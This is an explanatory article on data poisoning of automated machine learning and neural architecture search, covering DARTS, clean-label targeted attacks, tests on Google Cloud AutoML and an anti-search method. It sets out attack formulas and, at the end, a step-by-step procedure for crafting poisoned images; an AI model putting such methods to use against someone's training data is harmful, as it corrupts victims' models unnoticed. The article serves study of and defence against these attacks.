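# Data poisoning of automated machine learning and neural architecture search

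## How automated design uses data, and where poison enters

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds a predictive model from a dataset with little human help. It tries many designs, scores each on data, and returns the best. Neural architecture search (NAS) is the branch of AutoML that designs neural networks, using an algorithm to choose the network's structure from a set of candidates. Microsoft, Google and IBM all offer AutoML products, as Pang, Xi and colleagues noted in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021).

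Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a system learns from. The attacker changes some examples or adds new ones, and the fraction under the attacker's control is the poisoning budget. A conventional model has a fixed design, so poison can damage only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AutoML also uses the data to choose the design, so poison can lead the search to a worse architecture as well as give a good architecture worse weights. The two effects are easy to confuse because both lower accuracy.

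### The pipeline, stage by stage

*Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zöller and Huber, 2019) describes the usual order of work as cleaning the data, selecting or constructing features, and then fitting a model. A bank, for example, might follow these steps to predict loan defaults from a table with one row per past customer.

The software first cleans the data by filling in missing values, turning categories such as occupation into numbers, and putting the columns on a common scale. Each of these steps computes something from the table. For example, the software might replace a missing income with the average income, and scale the column by dividing by its largest value. A few inserted rows with extremely high incomes raise both the average and the maximum, which changes the processed values in legitimate rows too.

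The choice of framework determines whether poison can also change which cleaning steps run. *EDCA* (Simões and Correia, 2025) reports that most frameworks hard-code these steps or leave them to the user. AutoGluon analyses the dataset but then applies fixed steps, while TPOT searches over preprocessing operators. Simões and Correia's own system also lets an evolutionary algorithm choose the training rows. It scores each selection by the error on separate validation data, so corrupted validation rows could influence which training rows are kept.

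Feature selection keeps the columns that help predict the label (here, "defaulted" or "repaid") and drops the rest. It depends on the statistical relation between columns and labels, so an attacker who mislabels enough rows can make a useful column look like noise, or a useless one look informative. *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) lists feature selection among the methods that researchers had already attacked with mislabelled examples.

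Next the software picks a learner, meaning the type of model: a collection of decision trees, say, or a neural network whose architecture it must also choose. Each learner has hyperparameters, settings such as tree depth or learning rate that have to be in place before training starts. Many frameworks choose the learner and its settings together, since a fair comparison of learners needs decent settings for each. In simplified notation, Zöller and Huber's version of the problem is

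$$(A^*, \lambda^*) = \arg\min_{A,\,\lambda} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(A_\lambda \text{ trained on } D^{(i)}_{\text{train}};\; D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

Here $A$ ranges over learners and $\lambda$ over their hyperparameters. The software splits the data into $k$ parts. In round $i$, it trains on all parts but the $i$-th and measures the loss (the average error) on the part it left out. Each row is therefore used to train candidates in $k-1$ rounds and to evaluate them in one. A poisoned row can make a good candidate train badly, and it can also raise the candidate's measured loss when it is in the part left out.

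The last stage trains the chosen design. Poison in this stage affects the model through its weights, as it would in any other model. The earlier choices are based on the search data, which may differ from the final training set.

### Searching for an architecture

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides NAS into three parts. The search space is the set of operations and connections the algorithm can use to build a network. The search strategy is the rule for exploring that set, and performance estimation is the method for scoring a candidate, ideally without training it in full. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in a later survey with the same main title, report that common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than $10^{20}$ architectures. People define the search space in advance, so poisoned examples cannot alter it, though an attacker with access to the code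 could. The data's effect on the other two parts varies considerably between methods.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained architectures. At each step it picks parents with high validation accuracy, mutates them (for example, by swapping one operation for another), trains the children, and discards the oldest or weakest members. Reinforcement learning uses a second network, the controller, to propose architectures. The validation accuracy of each trained proposal is the controller's reward, and updates to the controller make high-scoring proposals more likely. In their original forms, both approaches train many networks from scratch. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reports that two leading image-classification results took 2,000 GPU-days with reinforcement learning and 3,150 with evolution. The data influence these searches only through each candidate's validation accuracy,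 so poison affects the search only if it changes how the candidates rank.

A supernet reduces the computation needed by combining all the candidate architectures in one large network with shared weights, so a single training run yields a rough score for every candidate. Researchers disagree about whether those scores rank architectures as separate training would, and White and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Differentiable search also adjusts the architecture by gradient descent, the same procedure of small, error-reducing steps that trains the weights, so images and labels influence the design thousands of times in one search.

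Training-free search scores untrained networks by a quantity that takes seconds to compute, often from one small batch of images and sometimes from no data at all. The search therefore uses very little data that an attacker could poison.

Some recent systems use a language model in the design process. In *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement* (2026), the language model receives the record of an earlier network from the same family and proposes either a training recipe or an edit to the architecture. An attacker might therefore also tamper with the archive of past results.

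### DARTS, step by step

DARTS, short for Differentiable Architecture Search, is the standard differentiable method. Liu and colleagues search for a small module called a cell and then stack copies of it. A cell is a graph. Its nodes hold intermediate results (for images, maps of detected features), and the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ carries an operation $o^{(i,j)}$. Each intermediate node adds up what arrives from the nodes before it:

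$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

The image-classification version has eight candidate operations for every edge. Four are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image to detect patterns, and two are pooling operations, which summarise neighbouring values. The remaining two are the skip connection, which copies its input forward unchanged, and "zero", which stands for no connection. These choices multiply to about $10^{18}$ architectures, far too many to try one by one. DARTS instead places all eight operations on every edge at once and mixes their outputs:

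$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x)$$

$\mathcal{O}$ is the set of candidates, and $\alpha_o^{(i,j)}$ is the architecture parameter of operation $o$ on that edge. The fraction, called a softmax, turns the parameters into positive weights that add up to one. All the parameters start at zero, so every operation begins with a weight of one eighth.

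Two sets of numbers now need fitting: the network weights $w$, such as the values inside the filters, and the architecture parameters $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues split the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, into two halves. They fit $w$ on one half, with loss $\mathcal{L}_{train}$, and $\alpha$ on the other, with loss $\mathcal{L}_{val}$:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

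Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, describe such problems in terms of a leader and a follower: the outer level fixes $\alpha$, and the inner level responds with the best weights for that $\alpha$. An exact solution would require training the network to completion before every small change to the architecture. DARTS lets a single training step of size $\xi$ stand in for complete training:

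$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \approx \nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha),\; \alpha\big)$$

The algorithm alternates between one step down this gradient to update $\alpha$ and one ordinary training step on $w$, for 50 passes over the data.

A poisoned image in the half of the data used to fit $\alpha$ affects the architecture parameters directly. A poisoned image in the other half affects them indirectly, by distorting the filters and so changing which operations lower the loss on the $\alpha$ half. If the split is random and the attacker can't control it, the poison will end up in both halves.

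The split also matters on clean data. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ on the same pooled data, test error was 4.16% with alternating updates and 3.56% with simultaneous updates, compared with 2.76% for the two-level version. They suspect that $\alpha$ overfits when it is fitted on the same data as the weights.

At the end of the search, Liu and colleagues convert the mixture into an ordinary network. Each edge keeps its strongest operation other than "zero", and each node keeps its two strongest incoming connections. They run the search four times and choose the cell that does best on the validation data after a short training run. They then discard the weights from the search, build a deeper network of 20 cells instead of 8, and train it from scratch for 600 passes.

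The final pick is all or nothing, which makes close races fragile. Take one edge and, to keep the arithmetic short, only two candidates: a convolution with parameter 0.2 and a skip connection with 0.1. The softmax weight of the convolution is

$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+e^{0.1}} = \frac{1.2214}{1.2214+1.1052} \approx 0.525$$

and the skip connection has the remaining 0.475, so the convolution wins. Now let poison move each parameter by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the convolution down to 0.14 and the skip connection up to 0.16:

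$$\frac{e^{0.14}}{e^{0.14}+e^{0.16}} = \frac{1.1503}{1.1503+1.1735} \approx 0.495$$

The skip connection now has a weight of 0.505, so it is selected. The mixture has hardly changed, but the final network copies its input forward at a point where it would have had a filter. Restoring the other six operations would shrink both weights but not change their order, which depends only on the two parameters.

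About 200 steps in one direction would be enough to shift $\alpha$ by 0.06, out of about 19,500 steps in the whole search. Liu and colleagues train $\alpha$ with a learning rate of 0.0003, and their optimiser, Adam, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step when successive gradients agree. But clean examples in the same batches push $\alpha$ the other way, and they far outnumber the poisoned ones when the poisoning budget is small, so an attacker can't rely on getting 200 such steps. The skip connection is at least a plausible operation for the search to choose wrongly, since White and colleagues cite several studies in which differentiable search favours skip connections even without an attacker.

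### Telling a bad architecture from bad weights

Suppose an experimenter poisons a dataset, runs DARTS on it, trains the resulting network on the same data and sees accuracy fall. DARTS may have chosen a poor architecture, or the architecture may be fine and the poison may have damaged the weights, as it would in any network. To separate the two effects, researchers search on poisoned data and then retrain on clean data, so that the poison can affect the final model only through the choice of architecture.

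This protocol suits methods that discard their search weights. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguish a search that returns an architecture from one that must return, within a time limit, a model ready to make predictions. Such a model includes its trained weights, so retraining it on clean data would test a different system from the one in use. The protocol also understates the damage to a victim who trains on the same poisoned data. It does match one realistic situation, in which people search on a small dataset to save compute and then reuse the cell elsewhere, as Liu and colleagues did when they moved their CIFAR-10 cell to the much larger ImageNet. If someone had poisoned only the small dataset, any harm to the final model would come through the architecture.

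Raw accuracy is a poor measure of that harm, because even a careless choice of architecture can score well. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 architectures drawn at random from the DARTS search space. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 97.03%, with the worst at 96.18% and the best at 97.56%. A search that failed completely and returned a random member of the space would, on average, land only half a point below the best of them. The useful quantity is the search gain:

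$$\text{search gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}$$

$\text{Acc}_{\text{search}}$ is the accuracy of the architecture that the search finds, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}$ is the average accuracy of architectures picked at random from the same space and trained in the same way. Yang and colleagues subtract $\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}$ from $\text{Acc}_{\text{search}}$ and divide the result by $\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}$ to get the percentage improvement over random selection. For DARTS, this was 0.32% on CIFAR-10 and −0.13% on Sport-8, a sports-recognition dataset.

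The baseline is easy to get wrong. Search gain is measured against random sampling, which draws one architecture and returns it. Lindauer and Hutter distinguish this from random search, which draws many and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with random search and reported 2.76% error for DARTS against 3.29% for the best of 24 random architectures. Yet in Yang and colleagues' much larger sample, the average architecture has an error of 2.97%, lower than the best of those 24. The original baseline was probably weak, and the true gain smaller than it first appeared.

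When a search improves accuracy only slightly, a small drop from poisoning can erase most of the gain. Suppose random architectures average 97.0% accuracy, a clean search finds one with 97.3%, and a poisoned search finds one with 97.1%. Poisoning lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, but it cuts the gain from searching from 0.3 points to 0.1, a loss of two thirds. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned four NAS algorithms and found that accuracy fell only marginally, even under large poisoning budgets, while the expected improvement could shrink substantially.

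Differences of this size are also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the initial weights. Accuracy differed between the two runs by 0.13 points on average and by as much as 0.39. A single poisoned run that ends 0.2 points lower is therefore weak evidence that the poison did harm, and a fair comparison needs repeated searches and retraining with both clean and poisoned data.

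## Clean-label and targeted poisoning, and attacks on a commercial AutoML service

Small drops in average accuracy matter to an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse, but other attackers want the model to work well except on a specific target. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage, where the attacker wants one particular bag to be labeled safe. As long as the system labels every other bag correctly, nobody has a reason to suspect the training data.

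### What the attacker wants

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by three goals. An indiscriminate, or availability, attack is meant to lower overall accuracy. A targeted attack is meant to cause an error on particular test inputs, often a single image, which the attacker leaves unaltered. A backdoor attack trains the model to give the attacker's label whenever an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in one corner. The attacker needs access to the input at test time to add the trigger, but doesn't have to choose the input in advance.

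AutoML gives attackers two more possible goals. Coalson and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the search to return a worse architecture. The victim is unlikely to notice, because nobody knows how good the best architecture would have been. The attacker can also waste the victim's computing time, since a victim who is unhappy with the result may keep running the search.

All of these goals fit a two-level optimisation problem, similar in form to the one DARTS solves:

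$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; G\big(w^*(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(P) \in \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}_{train}(D \cup P;\, w)$$

Here $P$ is the set of poisoned examples, $D$ is the clean data around them, and $w^*(P)$ stands for the weights that the victim's training produces from both. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains everything the attacker may do: how many examples to alter, by how much, and whether to change labels. The attacker's loss $G$ expresses the goal. For one chosen error, it is the model's loss on the target image $x_t$ with the attacker's label $y_{adv}$ in place of the true one:

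$$G = \mathcal{L}\big(x_t,\, y_{adv};\, w^*(P)\big)$$

This loss is small when the model confidently gives the wrong answer. For a backdoor, $G$ is the average of the same loss over many inputs that carry the trigger. For an indiscriminate attack, $G$ is minus the average loss on ordinary test images with their true labels. An attack on the architecture is harder to write down because $G$ depends on the architecture parameters $\alpha$ that the search finds. Since $\alpha$ is already the solution to a two-level problem, the attacker's problem has three levels.

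### Clean-label and targeted are separate properties

"Clean-label" restricts $\mathcal{C}$. The attacker may change inputs slightly, but every label must look right to a person who checks it. "Targeted" describes $G$. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, treat the two as separate properties, and attacks exist for every combination.

| | Goal: lower overall accuracy | Goal: one chosen error |
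|---|---|---|
| **Labels look correct** | Slight pixel changes, optimised to raise the error on images in general | Slight pixel changes that give a frog picture the internal features of one particular aeroplane |
| **Labels may be wrong** | Random label flipping | A copy of the target image, added with the wrong label |

The mislabelled copy is the simplest of the four. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that a model overfits the copy and then makes the same error on the original. But Zheng and Li point out in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* that the attack fails if the victim assigns the labels, because the copy then gets its correct label.

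Clean-label poisoning is weakest when it aims to lower overall accuracy. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) raised the error rate by only a few percentage points this way. They suspect the effect was small because the poison had to work on too many test images at once. In some backdoor attacks, the attacker mislabels the images that carry the trigger, but Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoor attacks, which leave the labels unchanged.

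Coalson and colleagues observe that targeted attacks are mostly clean-label. One practical reason is that an outsider can leave images on a website for a scraper to collect, but rarely decides how the victim labels them. These attacks are also hard to detect. Slight changes to a few hundred images may be enough to change one prediction while hardly affecting average accuracy, so neither the labels nor the accuracy figures look wrong to someone checking them. People often miss the altered images too. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poison from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the examples with altered images and unchanged labels.

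Huang and colleagues trained 72 copies of one network, ResNet20, at each of three poisoning levels (none, 0.5% and 5%) and found the validation curves indistinguishable. An AutoML search that ranks candidates by validation accuracy would therefore not reject a model that had learned the error the attacker intended. The poison probably wouldn't change the ranking much either, in which case targeted poisoning affects mainly the trained weights and has little effect on which architecture the search chooses.

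### Budget and knowledge

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% let the attacker poison 500, 2,500 and 5,000 images. At 1%, a random DARTS split puts about 250 poisoned images in each half of the data.

A poisoning budget that is a small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of one class. Targeted attacks usually take all their poison from the class whose label the attacker wants the model to give. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 1% budget covers a tenth of that class and a 10% budget covers all of it. Huang and colleagues point out that in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, a whole class is only 0.1% of the data.

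Most clean-label attacks also limit how much each image may change. The usual limit, $\varepsilon$, is the largest permitted change to any colour value in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 is about 3% of the scale, 16 is about 6%, and 32 is about 13%.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the victim. A white-box attacker knows the victim's model or training method in detail. Zheng and Li define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the architecture but not the weights, and a black-box attacker as one who knows neither. An attacker without the victim's weights makes the poison using a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's.

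Zheng and Li consider the grey-box assumption mild, because few architectures reach high accuracy and even a random guess may come close. That argument is weaker for architecture search, because even the victim does not know the architecture until the search ends, and the poison itself may influence the result. An attacker can know at most the search space and the algorithm, which is what Coalson and colleagues assume.

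### How clean-label targeted attacks work

To solve the two-level problem exactly, an attacker would have to differentiate through the victim's whole training run to work out how each pixel affects the final weights. That run would be about 100,000 steps in Huang and colleagues' setting. Practical attacks use approximations instead.

**Feature collision** leaves training out of the calculation. Shafahi and colleagues start with a base image $b$, say a frog, and a target image $t$, say an aeroplane that they want the model to call a frog. They then look for a poison image $p$ that looks like the frog to a person but has almost the same internal features as the aeroplane:

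$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2$$

$f(x)$ is the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes for image $x$ just before its final classification layer. The left-hand term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the base image's, and $\beta$ sets the balance. An annotator labels the result "frog". When the victim retrains the final layer, the class boundary has to shift to put the poison on the frog side. The target aeroplane's features are very close to the poison's, so it ends up there too.

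This works very well if the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the final layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that separates dogs from fish. One poison image among about 1,800 training images flipped the target's classification in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The task favoured the attack because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, and could fit every image, including the poison.

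A feature-collision attack with a single poison image fails when training updates all of the network's layers. The early layers adapt until the features of the poison, an image of a frog, look like a frog's again, while the target's features still look like an aeroplane's. Shafahi and colleagues reached a success rate of about 60% with 50 poison images, each with a faint overlay of the target at up to 30% opacity, but their network started from pretrained weights. Huang and colleagues found that feature collision never succeeded against networks trained from scratch, at any poisoning budget.

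In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) adapted feature collision to models the attacker cannot see, by surrounding the target with several poison images in the feature spaces of multiple surrogate models. The method still works best when the victim model's features stay nearly fixed, so feature collision is poorly suited to DARTS, which trains its final network from scratch. An AutoML tool that fine-tunes a pretrained network would be more vulnerable.

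**Unrolled training** looks a short way ahead instead. Huang and colleagues, who call their attack MetaPoison, take a partly trained surrogate with weights $w_0$, train a copy for two steps on data that includes the poison, and then adjust the poison according to the result:

$$w_1 = w_0 - a\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(D \cup P;\, w_0)$$

$$w_2 = w_1 - a\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(D \cup P;\, w_1)$$

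$$P \leftarrow P - b\, \nabla_P \mathcal{L}(x_t,\, y_{adv};\, w_2)$$

$a$ and $b$ are step sizes. The last line changes the poison images' pixels so that two training steps on them bring the surrogate a little closer to making the error the attacker wants. DARTS uses the same kind of shortcut, with a single step, to update $\alpha$.

The attacker's problem is harder than the one DARTS solves, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's initial weights or the order of the training images. Poison made on one surrogate network overfits to it and doesn't affect new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore average the attacker's loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restart each one from new random weights when its training ends. Making 500 poison images takes about six GPU-hours. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded against 40% to 90% of networks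 trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes.

The poison also works when only part of it gets into the training set. In a test on one target image, 500 images drawn at random from a set of 5,000 poisons were more effective than 500 that the researchers had optimised as a complete set. Splitting the data at random, as AutoML tools do, would probably not stop the attack.

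**Gradient matching** takes the mislabelled copy as its model. Training on a copy of the target with the wrong label would push the weights in a certain direction. A clean-label attacker can't insert the copy, but can alter other images until, together, they push the weights the same way. Geiping and colleagues compare two gradients:

$$g_t = \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_t,\, y_{adv};\, w), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

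$g_t$ is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce. $g_p$ is the combined gradient of the $n$ poison images, where $\Delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is its original label. The attack chooses the changes, within the limit $\varepsilon$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\, \|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a network with only two weights, if $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$, the cosine is $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so $\mathcal{B} = 0.04$. A poison gradient of $(40, 30)$ gives the same value, since only direction counts. Geiping and colleagues ignore length because gradients vary so much in length during training that no fixed set of images could match it throughout.

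They hold $w$ at the values of a network already trained on clean data and include only the poison images in the calculation, so the attack needs little compute. Poisoning ImageNet, which has over a million images, took less than four GPU-hours, while they estimate that MetaPoison would need more than 500 GPU-days. They match the gradients at only one set of weights, which is a weakness because the victim's training passes through many others. In a test run, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas clean training pushed the weights away from the attacker's error.

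Most victims also randomly crop and flip their training images, a practice called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, with a 1% budget and $\varepsilon = 16$, augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. When Geiping and colleagues also applied random crops and flips while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

In their comparison of attacks on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%. Success also depends heavily on the victim's architecture. On a benchmark with the tighter limit of $\varepsilon = 8$, poison made on ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. Poison made on a mixture of all three raised the figure for VGG11 to 35%, so an attacker who doesn't know the architecture can do better by using several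 to make the poison.

### The tests on Google Cloud AutoML

Researchers tested two of these attacks on Google Cloud AutoML, which accepted a labelled dataset and returned a trained model without revealing the architecture or training method. Both groups chose the "mobile-high-accuracy-1" model type.

| | Huang and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Unrolled training | Gradient matching |
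| **Dataset** | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, cut to just under 950,000 images |
| **Surrogate** | ResNet20 | ResNet-18 |
| **Budget** | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| **Largest pixel change** | 8 out of 255, plus a slight colour shift | 32 out of 255 |
| **Intended error** | Ten birds, each to be classified as a dog | One otter, to be classified as a Labrador retriever |
| **Models trained** | 20, two per bird | 5, all on the same poisoned data |
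| **Success rate** | Over 15% | 1 in 5 |

Poison made on the attacker's own surrogate model can therefore work in a commercial pipeline whose architecture, augmentation and training schedule the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues also saw little effect on validation accuracy, and each of the five ImageNet models classified 69% of the validation images correctly.

The success rates are very uncertain. With 20 models, each success adds five percentage points, so a rate just over 15% means only three or four successes. For one success in five, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 70%. All five runs also used the same otter image as the target, so the results measure how much the outcome varies between training runs, not between images. Geiping and colleagues add that "Labrador retriever" was among the model's five most likely labels in all five runs. With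 1,000 classes, that is good evidence that the poison had an effect, but a user who sees only the top answer would have seen the attack fail four times.

The ImageNet attacker also had a lot of control. The poisoned pictures came from the Labrador class, and 0.1% of a dataset with 1,000 classes is about one whole class, so nearly every Labrador picture must have been poisoned. The pixel changes were up to four times as large as the $\varepsilon = 8$ that had been enough for the same group's attacks on known ImageNet models. The attack would have been weaker if the attacker had controlled, for example, a tenth of the Labrador pictures, but neither test measured how much weaker.

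The tests also don't show whether the poison affected the choice of architecture. The service may have fitted an architecture to the uploaded data, or it may have given every customer who chose that model type the same network. The researchers couldn't check by retraining on clean images, because the service didn't reveal the architecture. The model type may also have affected the results. Its name suggests a small network for phones, and on the benchmark, poison made on ResNet-18 worked far better against MobileNet-V2 than against VGG11. Both tests date from 2020, so they are poor evidence about services sold now.

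### Whether the attacks still succeed

Researchers still test defences with feature collision and gradient matching. Han and colleagues used both to evaluate a new defence in 2026. The most detailed recent measurement of their strength comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They took 100 aeroplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine other classes, with a 1% budget and eight training runs per attack. Success rates averaged 78.94% but varied widely. The attack succeeded in every run for 58.67% of cases and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44%.

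To predict which images are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues measure how consistently clean models classify them:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big\{ f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t \big\}$$

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. $f_{m,n}$ is the $m$-th clean model after $n$ passes over the data, and the indicator is 1 when that model predicts the target's true label $y_t$. With 100 models and 40 passes, each image's score is based on 4,000 predictions. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

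The poison may have contributed little to some of the success on easy images. The attack succeeded in 98.61% of trials on one low-scoring car, but clean models recognised that car less than 3% of the time, so the poison may not have had to change much. Later in the analysis, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label because a clean model already gave the attacker's answer. The attacker in the luggage example also has to target a particular bag, whether or not it is easy to attack.

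The gap in success rates between high-scoring and low-scoring images widens with smaller poisoning budgets. For dogs, a generally vulnerable class, success rates with a 1% budget were 96.3% on high-scoring images and 98.8% on low-scoring ones. With a 0.1% budget, or 50 poison images, the rates fell to 26.3% and 66.2%.

These figures come from a white-box setting, in which the attacker knew the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. Xu and colleagues warn that success drops severely when the attacker has to rely on surrogates, so the figures are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast for an AutoML service. The victim model was also trained for only 40 epochs, compared with 600 for a final DARTS network.

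*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports backdoor tests with a visible L-shaped trigger, in which increasing training from 90 to 450 passes raised training accuracy but also made the poison more effective. Data augmentation helped the defender considerably. It is uncertain whether these results hold for clean-label targeted poison, particularly since Geiping and colleagues had already shown how an attacker can prepare for augmentation.

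Attacks on overall accuracy have become much stronger. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes an attack that altered 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,250 images, and cut accuracy from about 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one point. The new attack computes gradients through the entire training run, which earlier researchers had considered infeasible for deep networks. The method first makes these gradients usable by modifying the training setup, for instance by widening the network and scaling down its final output. The attack changes labels as well as pixels, so it isn't clean-label. The attacker must also be able to run and differentiate the training procedure, whereas a customer of Google's service in 2020 could not even see which network they had been given.

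## Poison designed to make architecture search choose badly

An attacker who wants to spoil an architecture search must first learn what a bad architecture looks like, and then make images that lead the search towards it. Getting a single image misclassified doesn't require that first step, because the attacker can specify the goal from the start. Coalson and colleagues carried out both steps against DARTS in a 2024 preprint, published before their comparison of four search algorithms. They chose DARTS because it searches by gradient descent, which lets an attacker calculate how each pixel affects the architecture parameters $\alpha$.

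### Anti-search

DARTS adjusts $\alpha$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Coalson and colleagues ran the same search with the sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anti}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

Lowering this quantity raises the ordinary loss, so the search moves towards designs that classify badly. The method is called anti-search. On CIFAR-10, the architectures it found reached 93.46% accuracy after full training, compared with 97.20% for normal DARTS and 96.88% for architectures picked at random from the same space. Each figure is an average over five architectures.

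The difference was easy to see in the normal cell. DARTS designs normal cells, which keep the feature maps at the same size, and reduction cells, which halve them. The normal cell in the original DARTS study has four convolutions and some skip connections. The worst one from anti-search has no convolutions and consists almost entirely of pooling, which can summarise patterns that earlier layers have found but has no filters to learn new ones.

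Random sampling is unlikely to turn up such a cell. A normal cell has four nodes with two incoming connections each, and three of the seven usable operations contain no convolution. If every connection received one of the seven at random, the chance of a cell without convolutions would be

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{8} \approx 0.0011$$

or about one in 880. This helps explain why the worst of the 214 random architectures that Yang and colleagues trained still reached 96.18%. The DARTS space looks almost harmless in a random sample, yet it contains designs more than three points below the average.

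Anti-search gives the attacker a target and roughly shows how much a perfect attack could reduce accuracy. It isn't an attack itself, because an outsider can't reverse the sign in the victim's code.

### Turning the target into poisoned images

Coalson and colleagues keep the labels correct and aim for cells with few convolutions and many pooling operations or skip connections. In slightly simplified notation, their attack minimises

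$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{i<j} \left( \sum_{o\, \notin\, \text{conv}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o^{(i,j)}} \;-\; \sum_{o\, \in\, \text{conv}} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_o^{(i,j)}} \right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the supernet's cross-entropy loss on the poisoned images and "conv" is the set of four convolutions. DARTS moves each parameter against its derivative, so an operation with a negative derivative gains weight and one with a positive derivative loses it.

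For example, an edge might have one convolution and one pooling operation. If an unaltered image gives a derivative of $-0.03$ for the convolution and $+0.03$ for pooling, the objective is $0.03 - (-0.03) = 0.06$, and a search step on this image strengthens the convolution. The attacker adjusts the pixels until the derivatives are, say, $+0.02$ and $-0.02$. The objective falls to $-0.04$, and a search step on the altered image strengthens pooling instead.

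The two derivatives are equal and opposite because adding the same amount to every parameter on an edge leaves the softmax weights unchanged, which means the derivatives on that edge add up to zero. Pushing the convolutions down as a group therefore pushes the other operations up as a group, but the formula doesn't determine which of them gains.

To make the poison, Coalson and colleagues pick training images at random, from any class, and repeat the following steps 250 times:

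1. Add the current pixel changes to the images, then crop and flip them at random, so that the poison survives the victim's own augmentation.
2. Compute the objective on each supernet in an ensemble of surrogates, and average the results.
3. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the average, and cut back any change larger than the limit, $\varepsilon = 16$.

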